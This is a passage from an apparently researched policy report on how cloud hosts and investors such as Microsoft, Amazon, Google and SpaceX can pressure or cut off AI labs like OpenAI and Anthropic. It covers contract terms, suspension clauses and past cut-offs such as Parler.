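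None of the companies' four statements on their contract in 2025 and 2026 mentions the Deployment Safety Board.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Another safeguard limited Microsoft's rights from the start. OpenAI aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described in 2019 as a system able to master a field to world-expert level, and more fields than any one human. It licensed only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. In written testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Altman said AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, so in principle a board that did not answer to investors would decide what to do with the most powerful models, and Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover them.

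The AGI clause therefore gave OpenAI a way to limit Microsoft's power over it, but it also gave both companies a financial interest in how a vague term was interpreted. OpenAI could free itself of obligations by declaring that it had built AGI, and Microsoft stood to lose by agreeing. The October 2025 deal required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration.

The same deal took away most of what the nonprofit would have gained from a declaration of AGI. The declaration was originally a way to limit who could use a very powerful model, but Microsoft's rights to models and products now covered those built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the statement did not define. A verified declaration would still have ended the API exclusivity, the revenue share and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, the last of which was due to expire in 2030 anyway.

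In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. The April amendment ended Microsoft's exclusivity outright and made the revenue share run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley takes this wording to mean that the AGI clause is gone. The Next Web agrees, although it wrongly says that Microsoft would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The April announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or the research methods, so part of the clause may still apply to those methods. Microsoft's licence to the models runs to 2032 whatever OpenAI builds.

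### November 2023 as a test of leverage

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. It relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, who accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. Five days later the board, with Sutskever's vote, reinstated Altman.

Microsoft had no formal power to bring this about. Six months earlier, Altman had told the Senate that Microsoft had no seat on the board and did not control OpenAI. Nadella testified that he had no prior knowledge of the dismissal, according to Courthouse News, even though Microsoft had committed $13 billion, hosted all of OpenAI's work and had a say in some "major decisions".

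Microsoft's influence came from its ability to hire OpenAI's staff. It announced that it would employ everyone at OpenAI, and hundreds of them said they would leave. If they had, the board would have kept control of an organisation with few people left in it. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy the company. Many technology firms could have offered jobs, but Microsoft also had a licence to the technology the staff had been working on and the kind of computers they had been using. A team that moved there could therefore have resumed similar work fairly soon.

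Nobody in the trial coverage by Piedmont Exedra and GeekWire describes Microsoft threatening to switch off OpenAI's machines. Microsoft's computing power seems to have mattered because it made the company's job offers credible. Exclusive hosting may have mattered less than the licence and the money, since the offers would have been nearly as attractive if OpenAI had also rented computing power from Amazon.

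How much Microsoft contributed to the reversal is less clear. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the board heard reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The staff might have revolted without Microsoft's offer of jobs, though the offer would have made it easier to threaten to resign.

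Lawyers at the trial also disagreed about Microsoft's part in choosing the new board. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told reporters Nadella had confirmed that he would "personally vet and approve" its members. According to GeekWire, Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He had objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. His opinion would have been difficult to ignore, because Microsoft was OpenAI's only host and largest backer, and most of OpenAI's staff had nearly left for Microsoft days earlier.

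McCauley had joined the board believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". Its directors acted partly because of a safety concern, and Microsoft's offer helped defeat them. Whether or not they judged Altman correctly, Microsoft used its leverage to protect a business partner and an investment, and its reported objections to new directors were about competition.

### How long the control lasted

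Microsoft's exclusive rights repeatedly ended sooner than the companies had said they would. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that its exclusivity on OpenAI's API would continue for the life of a contract running to 2030. In October the two companies said it would last until AGI, but it ended six months later.

OpenAI needed more computing power than it wanted to buy from one company, and Amazon was willing to invest tens of billions of dollars to become a supplier. Each new deal gave OpenAI more to lose by keeping the old restrictions. Microsoft could have sued, but it owned more than a quarter of OpenAI. Foley reports that OpenAI also accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. A ruling that kept OpenAI off Amazon's cloud might have made OpenAI less able to pay for those orders.

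Microsoft also received financial benefits in return for what it gave up. The 2025 restructuring removed a cap on its investment returns, and the April 2026 amendment freed it from paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which is 20% according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE. Those payments are capped at a total of $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire. By the time of the amendment, Microsoft needed exclusivity less because it was releasing its own models and working with Anthropic. One analyst quoted by Foley thought the change would also help with regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft.

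A safety policy that relied on Microsoft's position in 2023 would therefore have been out of date by early 2025, because the two companies changed the terms for commercial rather than safety reasons. Outsiders learned of each change when it was announced. Microsoft's most durable right has been its licence, which still applies if OpenAI moves its work to other clouds.

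## Does using several clouds free a lab from its hosts?

OpenAI reduced its dependence on Microsoft by signing contracts with other cloud companies. Anthropic already spreads its work across several hosts, and in October 2026 it had to publish some of the terms of those deals because it was about to go public. No single host could now take Claude offline completely. But Anthropic has promised each of its three biggest cloud suppliers tens of billions of dollars, which it owes even if it moves its work elsewhere. It also seems to have few machines to spare if one of those suppliers leaves.

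### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft each set a minimum that it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the figures from the October prospectus. Anthropic raised the figure for Google in an amendment on 2 November (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

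| Host | Minimum commitment | Period | When Anthropic may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion ($114.5 billion in October) | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't remedy it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same; Anthropic may also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

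If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. If it moved all its Amazon work to Google after spending $30 billion with Amazon, it could still owe Amazon as much as $80 billion. Spread evenly over the contracts, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year by Sean's arithmetic, or half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Together, the three minimums make up less than a third of that total.

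The exit term is narrow, so Anthropic would still owe the minimum if a host launched a better rival to Claude or pressed Anthropic to change how a model behaves. It could get out only if the host had also broken the contract. Anthropic could move its work to another cloud in protest, but it would then pay twice for the same computing.

The same term gives the hosts a reason not to cut a lab off wrongfully. If Amazon cut Anthropic off without the right to, that would probably count as a serious breach, and Anthropic could end the contract if Amazon didn't restore the service. Amazon would then lose whatever remained of the $110 billion. But if the contract allowed the cut-off, Anthropic might lose the machines and still owe some of the money.

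Outsiders can't tell when the contracts let a cloud provider cut off a lab. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its October prospectus. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease and two office leases, but no hosting contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed. US rules let a company withhold details that it treats as confidential and that aren't material to investors. The public therefore doesn't know what grounds Amazon has negotiated for suspending Anthropic, though it does know when Anthropic may leave Amazon.

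### Shares without votes, money with conditions

Amazon was to hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the share sale in November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also kept convertible notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted them all into shares.

These holdings are still non-voting, except where the law requires a vote, but ordinary shares wouldn't have given Amazon much more say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the board. With one vote per share, Amazon would have had about 7% of the total.

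The investment agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, which weakens the protection for Anthropic. Amazon's 14.7% stake is already above 12%, so either Amazon waived the cap or the agreement counts ownership differently.

Google and Amazon have both promised Anthropic more money, subject to conditions. Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, which also lets Anthropic ask for up to $20 billion more by December 2030. Zinner reports that the additional money depends on certain computing contracts with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer payments tied to the revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing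 capacity under its contracts with Amazon. Amazon supplies that capacity, so it presumably has some influence over how soon Anthropic reaches the milestones.

Broadcom's financing is even more restrictive. It committed $42 billion that Anthropic can use only to pay rent on equipment leased from Broadcom, according to Rijo. Interest is normally 9% but rises to 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

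Conditions like these probably give an investor more influence than votes would. With 7% of the votes, Amazon would lose almost any vote against the founders, but a missed milestone could hold up $5 billion without a vote. The conditions also reward growth. If Anthropic delayed a model for six months because of a worrying safety test, and its revenue then fell below a target, Google could defer a payment even if everyone at Google agreed with the delay. How likely this is depends on the targets, which Anthropic blacked out. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them.

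The money Google and Amazon have yet to provide now looks modest beside Anthropic's other funds. Google agreed to buy $10 billion of shares alongside the November sale, which probably reduced its remaining promise to about $10 billion. Amazon's $15 billion brings the total to about $25 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, by Sean's account, and it raised another $81.3 billion in the share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It could manage for some time if both hosts withheld their money, but losing their machines would hurt it much sooner.

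### What the Federal Trade Commission found in 2025

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had already looked at an earlier generation of these deals. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic.

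The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, as well as some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend a large part of the money invested in them on their partner's cloud services. In return they got computing power, sometimes at a discount. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that their competitors couldn't get.

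The report warned that such deals could make it harder for other AI companies to get computing power and engineers, and more expensive for the labs to switch to another cloud. It did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

Exclusivity has weakened since then, as Microsoft's retreat shows, and Anthropic has added Microsoft and SpaceX as hosts. Switching has become more expensive in one respect, because Anthropic now owes very large minimum payments to three hosts at once. The circular flow of money that the staff described has also continued, and Broadcom's notes are the clearest example.

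### How much spare capacity does a lab need?

To see when an extra host helps, suppose a lab has 100 units of computing capacity from four hosts and needs 80 to serve its customers. It has 20 units to spare, so if a host that supplies *c* units leaves, the lab's unmet demand is *c* − 20, or zero if *c* is 20 or less. The last column repeats the calculation for a busier lab that needs 95 units.

| Host that leaves | Units it supplied | Units left | Unmet demand if the lab needs 80 | Unmet demand if it needs 95 |
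|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 10 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 0 | 15 |
| D | 10 | 90 | 0 | 5 |

If the lab needs 80 units, either C or D can leave without causing a shortage. If it needs 95, there will be a shortage if any of the four leaves, even though their shares haven't changed. A host's power therefore depends on the lab's spare capacity as well as the host's share. Spare capacity that covers one departure may not cover two. If C and D left in the same month, the lab that needs 80 units would be 10 short.

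To protect itself against losing A, the lab that needs 80 units would have to rent another 20 from the other hosts and leave them idle most of the time. That would be expensive, because the lab would pay rent on the idle units and forgo the revenue from customers who want to use them.

Anthropic seems closer to the busier lab. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 to $5 billion spent on short-term capacity. A company with many idle machines would have had little reason to spend so much at short notice. The purchases also suggest that a lab with enough cash can find some replacement capacity quickly, at least when it isn't trying to replace a whole hyperscaler.

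Much of the capacity in Anthropic's contracts doesn't exist yet. In April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, which it expected to start arriving in 2027 (Anthropic 2026). Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were late, as Sean notes. If Anthropic's capacity were late too, it could save money by canceling the undelivered blocks, but it would still have to find the machines somewhere else.

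A lab that loses a host can also lose the customers who bought through it. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Suppose host A had also sold 15 of the lab's 80 units of demand, and those customers chose another model on A's platform when the lab left. The lab's shortfall would be 5 units instead of 20, but it would lose nearly a fifth of its business. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported, but Anthropic would still owe minimum payments to its remaining hosts.

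### Moving between kinds of chip

The example assumes that any unit of capacity can replace any other, but software written for Nvidia chips doesn't run on TPUs or Trainium without changes. Engineers have to rewrite or retune the small programs that do most of the arithmetic. They also have to change how the weights are divided among chips, because the new chips have different amounts of memory, and test whether the model's answers are still as good.

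Mistakes at this stage can be hard to spot. In August 2025 Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPU servers, and Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in its answers to questions in English. Around the same time, a fault in the TPU compiler (the program that turns software into instructions for the chip) made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic disclosed both problems in September. It had already been running Claude on TPUs for some time, so a lab moving to an unfamiliar chip in an emergency should expect more trouble.

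Suppose a host leaves and 10 of the remaining units can't run the work that host was running. The lab that needs 80 units would then be short by 30 if it lost A, 20 if it lost B and 10 if it lost C. This gives C leverage over the lab that it didn't have when all the lab's chips were interchangeable.

Anthropic has software for several makes of chip, but it can still replace some hosts more easily than others. Microsoft and many smaller companies rent out Nvidia chips, so work that runs on one company's machines can move to another's with fairly little change. A lab that uses Amazon's Trainium chips has to replace the chips as well as the host if it leaves, because Amazon offers them through its own cloud.

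Google's TPU chips are becoming less tied to its own data centres. Anthropic has agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, and Zinner describes Google as only one of the suppliers. Having other suppliers could make it easier for Anthropic to leave Google as a host, but it would still depend on Google's chip design.

### How much the hosts depend on the labs

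The cloud companies have also come to rely on a few customers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports the two labs' combined share of signed contracts for AI computing. The total includes the upper limits of some contracts, which the labs may never reach, so the hosts can't count on the full amount.

Sean calculated that Anthropic's $110 billion is about 19% of the $578 billion in cloud orders that Amazon reported at the end of September. AIStockWire puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined commitments to Amazon at $248 billion. If Amazon counts all of that as orders, the two labs make up about 43% of its order book. OpenAI alone accounted for 45% of Microsoft's order book in early 2026.

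Google's dependence on Anthropic is harder to measure. In May 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion over five years, more than 40% of Google's order book. The minimum in Anthropic's November filing would be about a quarter of the same order book. The two figures may not cover the same agreements.

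An order book adds up many years of future sales, so these percentages can make a host look more fragile than it is. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared one year of Anthropic's commitment with each supplier's total revenue. It came to 4.1% for Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon, and any of them could lose Anthropic and remain very profitable. For Akamai, a much smaller cloud company, it was 39%, and for Nscale it was about 23 times revenue. These smaller hosts could hardly afford to drop Anthropic, though they also supply less of what it needs.

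Amazon has more at stake as an investor than as a supplier. It valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. This holding could make Amazon reluctant to cut off Claude even if the model turned out to be dangerous, since news of the cut-off would probably reduce the holding's value.

Amazon could also hurt Anthropic much faster than Anthropic could hurt Amazon. Amazon could stop serving Claude from its data centres within hours. If Anthropic retaliated by giving its next contract to another host, Amazon would feel the loss only over several years.

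## When may a host suspend a lab's service?

The standard terms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft let them suspend a customer immediately in urgent cases. Amazon and Google can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The largest AI labs negotiate their own terms, most of which are not public. Outsiders know more about SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, because Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has described it on X and both companies have described it to investors.

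### The standard terms

A suspension clause lets a host stop a customer's service temporarily, while termination ends the contract. AWS (2026) last updated its Customer Agreement in June. Google Cloud has revised its terms several times this year. Microsoft has more than one standard contract for Azure, and the Online Subscription Agreement on its Azure site dates from March 2019.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
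|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers suspension | A security risk to AWS or anyone else; possible harm to other customers; possible legal liability for AWS or a third party; possible fraud; a serious breach; unpaid bills; insolvency | A breach of the acceptable use policy or other restrictions; a threat to Google's services or other customers; a suspected break-in; a legal requirement; late payment | A breach of the acceptable use policy or other terms; a need to prevent unauthorised access to customer data; an unanswered infringement claim; unpaid bills |
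| Who decides | AWS, which must be reasonable | Google, which must be reasonable on the main urgent grounds | Microsoft, which must be reasonable if it skips the notice |
| How much notice | None beyond the message announcing the suspension | 24 hours to correct a breach of the policy; none in urgent cases | Some notice, except in urgent cases; 30 days for unpaid bills |
| How much may stop | Any or all services | All or part of the customer's use | The minimum necessary part, for as long as the problem lasts |
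| What the customer can do | Fix the problem, or go to arbitration; no damages for downtime or lost profits | Fix the problem, or appeal to Google; no damages for lost revenue | Fix the problem within 60 days; no damages for lost revenue |

AWS has given itself the widest grounds for suspension. Several apply even if the customer has done nothing wrong. For example, AWS can suspend a customer whose use "could" expose AWS or a third party to liability. It can suspend service as soon as it gives notice, and emailed notice takes effect when sent, even if the customer never receives it. Microsoft has accepted the tightest limits on its power to suspend. In separate terms for its online services, it also promises that when a customer breaks its acceptable use policy, it will suspend service only to the extent reasonably necessary.

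Google's 24-hour rule offers less protection than it seems to. The clause on urgent cases overrides it and covers any breach of a list of restrictions, which includes a ban on violating the acceptable use policy. Read literally, this lets Google skip the 24 hours for any violation of that policy. Customers also used to have 30 days to fix a serious breach, but since September 2026 Google has been able to end the contract immediately if it reasonably decides that the breach cannot be fixed, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas also recorded that Google extended its list of restrictions in October to cover AI agents.

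All three companies hold customers responsible for what their users do. AWS's acceptable use policy (2021), for example, forbids customers to "facilitate or allow others to use" its services for fraud, hacking or the promotion of serious harm. A service with millions of users will always have some who break the rules, so a host that wanted to suspend a lab could probably find a breach on any given day. The lab's best defence would be that it had tried to prevent the abuse. AWS says it may consider a customer's processes for finding and removing forbidden content, and a lab on Google Cloud could use its 24 hours to ban the offending user.

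A customer that wins a dispute over a suspension may still get little money. AWS accepts no liability for downtime or lost profits and can keep charging fees during a suspension. Google and Microsoft exclude lost revenue, and all three generally cap damages at roughly what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. An order to restore the service would be worth more to a lab, and under AWS's American terms an arbitrator can make one. Google has its own appeal process and says it answers most appeals within two business days. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* explain that a suspension shuts down running work, so the customer's software stays off in the meantime.

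A customer can also lose its files if its host ends the contract. If AWS ends a contract on 30 days' notice, it keeps the customer's files for another 30 days and lets the customer retrieve them after paying its bills. AWS makes no such promise when it ends the contract because of a breach or an unresolved security risk. Microsoft can delete a customer's data if the customer hasn't dealt with the reasons for a suspension within 60 days. A small developer that kept the only copy of its weights with its host could lose the model.

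Microsoft's 2019 agreement gives it no general right to end a paid subscription without a reason. But pay-as-you-go subscriptions renew every month on whatever terms Microsoft has posted by then.

### What the largest labs sign

These standard terms bind small developers, but probably not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google Cloud's online terms do not apply to customers who have signed an "offline variant", meaning a separate agreement (Google Cloud, 2025). A lab would also be foolish to promise Amazon $110 billion over ten years if Amazon could end the contract after 30 days.

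The standard terms still show what a host asks for when it has more bargaining power than the customer. A large lab can probably negotiate longer notice, a narrower list of triggers and a right to talk to senior managers before the host suspends any service. But no host is likely to give up the right to act immediately against an attack on its own systems.

### What SpaceX and Anthropic have disclosed

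Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*), but he now wrote on X that he had spent time with senior members of its team and been impressed. In another post, he said that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes the posts and describes this as a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

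No published contract text is known to include this right. Roytburg reported that the press release did not mention it and that it was unclear whether the contract did. If the contract doesn't include it, Musk's post probably has no legal effect, because one side can't normally add a term to a signed agreement by announcing it. The companies' filings and Musk's later posts describe a different way for SpaceX to take the machines back.

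| Date in 2026 | Source | Monthly payment | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months | On 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Musk's posts on X | Not stated | After a "180 day lease", with 90 days' notice |
| June | SpaceX's updated prospectus | $1.25 billion | Notice possible from about August, so the deal could end by early November |
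| October | Anthropic's prospectus | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything | Notice possible from January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other, so they could end by early April and the end of May |

The May prospectus led to headlines about a three-year deal worth nearly $45 billion, such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The passage Willison (2026) reproduced from the prospectus mentions the 90 days' notice but no minimum period. Musk then said SpaceX had not committed to several years. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* puts the revenue from a six-month deal at $7.5 billion at most.

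The Next Web took Musk to mean a 180-day commitment followed by a right to cancel on 90 days' notice. The June prospectus suggests a shorter commitment. If neither side could give notice for roughly the first 90 days, and the notice period lasted another 90, the deal could end about 180 days after it began. That fits Musk's description, so he and the prospectus were probably describing the same contract.

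The exit term also helped SpaceX keep the contract private. The day after Musk's posts, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, asked whether SpaceX had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX based its case for not filing them on the 90-day exit. Because the agreements are private, the public can't check whether they contain a clause about harm to humanity.

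Anthropic's deal with SpaceX more than doubled in size between June and October, and the first date for giving notice moved from August to January, so Anthropic gained both machines and time. The later dates come from Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX has told its investors only that its agreements run for "a number of months" before notice can be given.

### Why the right to leave matters more

To use a clause about harm, SpaceX would have to claim that Claude had harmed humanity, and Anthropic could dispute the claim in court. SpaceX could instead give 90 days' notice without claiming anything, whether it was worried about safety, wanted the chips for Grok, its own AI model, or had a higher offer from another customer. Musk has already given a commercial reason. He wrote that if computing capacity became "super tight", SpaceX "might need it back at some point".

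SpaceX can also use the right as leverage without ever giving notice. From January it could ask Anthropic for a higher price, or even for a change in how Claude answers political questions, and Anthropic would know that refusing might lead SpaceX to give notice. Such a threat is hard to challenge because the contract allows SpaceX to carry it out.

How well it worked would depend on how much Anthropic needed the machines, and the size of the bill suggests that the need is great. The SpaceX agreements would cost $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the amended filing, Anthropic expects to pay about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027 under its longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and others. SpaceX may charge more per chip than the others, so its share of Anthropic's computing capacity could be smaller than its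 share of the bill.

Ninety days would give Anthropic very little time to replace SpaceX's capacity. Anthropic has arranged another $213.8 billion of capacity, but each deal either depends on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or lets one side cancel. Only about $4.3 billion of that spending falls before October 2027.

SpaceX has its own reasons to keep serving Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report from late October that Anthropic was SpaceX's largest customer. Musk has also promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" and to provide a "reasonable off-ramp". In May, Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Roytburg, put the chance of the deal lasting two years at 80%. His doubts were mostly about Musk, who "can change his mind". Anthropic has the same right to end the deal, which it lacks with Google and Amazon. Once it had enough machines elsewhere, it could leave SpaceX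 without owing years of minimum payments.

A right to end the contract on notice is much less useful in an emergency. If Claude began causing serious damage, SpaceX would have to keep the machines running for three more months unless another part of the contract let it stop sooner. SpaceX may well have an ordinary suspension clause like those of the hyperscalers, which would work better in an emergency than Musk's.

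### "Harm humanity" as a contract term

If the contract contained Musk's sentence word for word, the trigger would be both too narrow and too broad. It refers to "actions" by the AI that "harm" humanity, so a dangerous model that hadn't yet done anything would not meet it. A model that explained to a terrorist how to make a weapon might not meet it either, because Anthropic could argue that the terrorist had acted and Claude had only answered a question. Yet someone who thought Claude's political views or its effect on jobs were bad for humanity could say that Claude had already met it. AWS's triggers are also broad, but an arbitrator would have some idea of how to judge a security risk or a legal liability.

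Musk doesn't specify in that sentence who would decide, and Willison presumes that Musk would. AWS also makes the first decision under its own terms, but that decision has to be reasonable, and the customer can ask an arbitrator to review it. Musk's sentence includes no such standard. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, and Musk's opinion of Anthropic changed completely within three months.

The sentence also doesn't provide for any notice. "Reclaim the compute" seems to mean taking back all the machines, even if only one model or one group of users had caused the harm. Microsoft's standard terms would limit a suspension to the necessary part. Anthropic would have no stated way to get the machines back by fixing the problem, and SpaceX could rent them to someone else the next day.

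A court might fill some of these gaps, for example by requiring SpaceX to act in good faith. But that would take months, and Anthropic would be without the machines in the meantime. A workable safety clause would need to describe the danger in advance (such as a model that can carry out certain kinds of cyberattack), name someone other than a competitor to confirm that the danger exists, and let the lab restore its service by withdrawing the model.

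### If the model is dangerous and the lab has broken no rule

Suppose a lab releases a model after testing it properly and obeying every law. A month later, outside researchers discover that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Nobody has misused it yet, and the lab thinks the researchers are exaggerating and refuses to withdraw it. The lab rents its machines on standard terms.

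AWS could probably suspend the lab that day. It might struggle to call the model a "security risk", since that phrase most naturally refers to computer security in a cloud contract. But the contract also allows suspension if the lab's use of AWS's machines "could" expose AWS to liability. AWS could reasonably conclude that it does, because if someone released a virus made with the model's help, victims might sue AWS as well as the lab. AWS could offer to restore the service if the lab withdrew the model, which would in effect give AWS a veto over the release.

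Google would have a weaker case. Its terms let it act immediately to protect its own services, its other customers and those customers' users, but they don't mention the general public. Google could clearly suspend a model immediately if it was attacking other companies on Google Cloud, but might not be able to do so just because a model could provide dangerous information about viruses. Google also forbids "High Risk Activities" and could argue that running this model was one of them. If that argument failed, it could give 30 days' notice.

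Microsoft would have the least power to suspend service under its 2019 agreement, which does not allow suspension for danger alone. It would have to show that the lab had broken the acceptable use policy or another term, which the lab hasn't done in this example. It could ask the lab to withdraw the model, or it could change its terms before the next renewal.

The hosts would have more freedom on their own model platforms. AWS and Google normally promise customers 12 months' notice before withdrawing an important feature, which might include a popular model. AWS makes an exception for emergencies and Google for serious security risks, so either could probably remove the model from its catalogue quickly.

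The standard terms permit hosts to act in all these cases but don't require them to act, or to look for dangerous models. AWS promises not to look at customers' content except to run its services or obey the law, so it would probably learn of the danger from the researchers or the press. Google's terms let it examine a customer's applications and data, but only when investigating a possible breach of its acceptable use policy.

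A government could make it much easier for AWS to stop serving a lab, because AWS may end a contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". Under that wording, an official might not need a court order, or even a law that forbids the model. Google's terms are stricter on Google, which must reasonably believe that continuing the service would break the law.

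## What happened when hosts cut customers off?

In the best-documented cut-offs by cloud companies, Amazon shut off a social network in 2021, and Microsoft stopped services to an oil refiner and an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. None of these customers was an AI lab, and they differed from OpenAI and Anthropic in important ways, but their cases are the best evidence of how hosts use their power to suspend service and how customers can respond.

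### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a social network, popular with American conservatives, that removed as few posts as possible. It had been an AWS customer since 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts by January 2021. AWS said it had complained repeatedly to Parler over several weeks about posts that encouraged violence. On 6 January, supporters of President Donald Trump rioted at the US Capitol. On 9 January, AWS emailed Parler to say that it would suspend all services at 11.59 p.m. the next day, because Parler couldn't comply with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler went offline on the night of the deadline.

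Parler sued the next morning and asked for an order restoring its service. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) rested largely on the contract. Parler relied on a clause that gave a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach, but the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend service, and a breach by Parler gave it that right. Parler didn't deny that it was in breach, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence".

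Parler also accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter, a larger rival, because AWS had taken no action against similar posts on Twitter. Rothstein found no evidence of a conspiracy. AWS had recently signed a contract to host Twitter's main service but wasn't hosting it yet, so it had nothing to suspend.

Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction". Rothstein accepted that such harm might be irreparable, but Parler had to show that it was likely, and had admitted that money could make up for much of it. A customer under AWS's current standard terms would fare badly under the same reasoning, because those terms exclude damages for downtime and lost profits. Ruling two weeks after the riot, Rothstein also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent posts.

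The ruling was preliminary and left Parler free to pursue its claims. Parler returned in mid-February with a smaller host, about five weeks after it went offline.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. A Dutch data centre held as much as 8,000 terabytes of these recordings, according to a follow-up Guardian report that the Irish Examiner carried as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence officers could play back and analyse the calls of an entire population.

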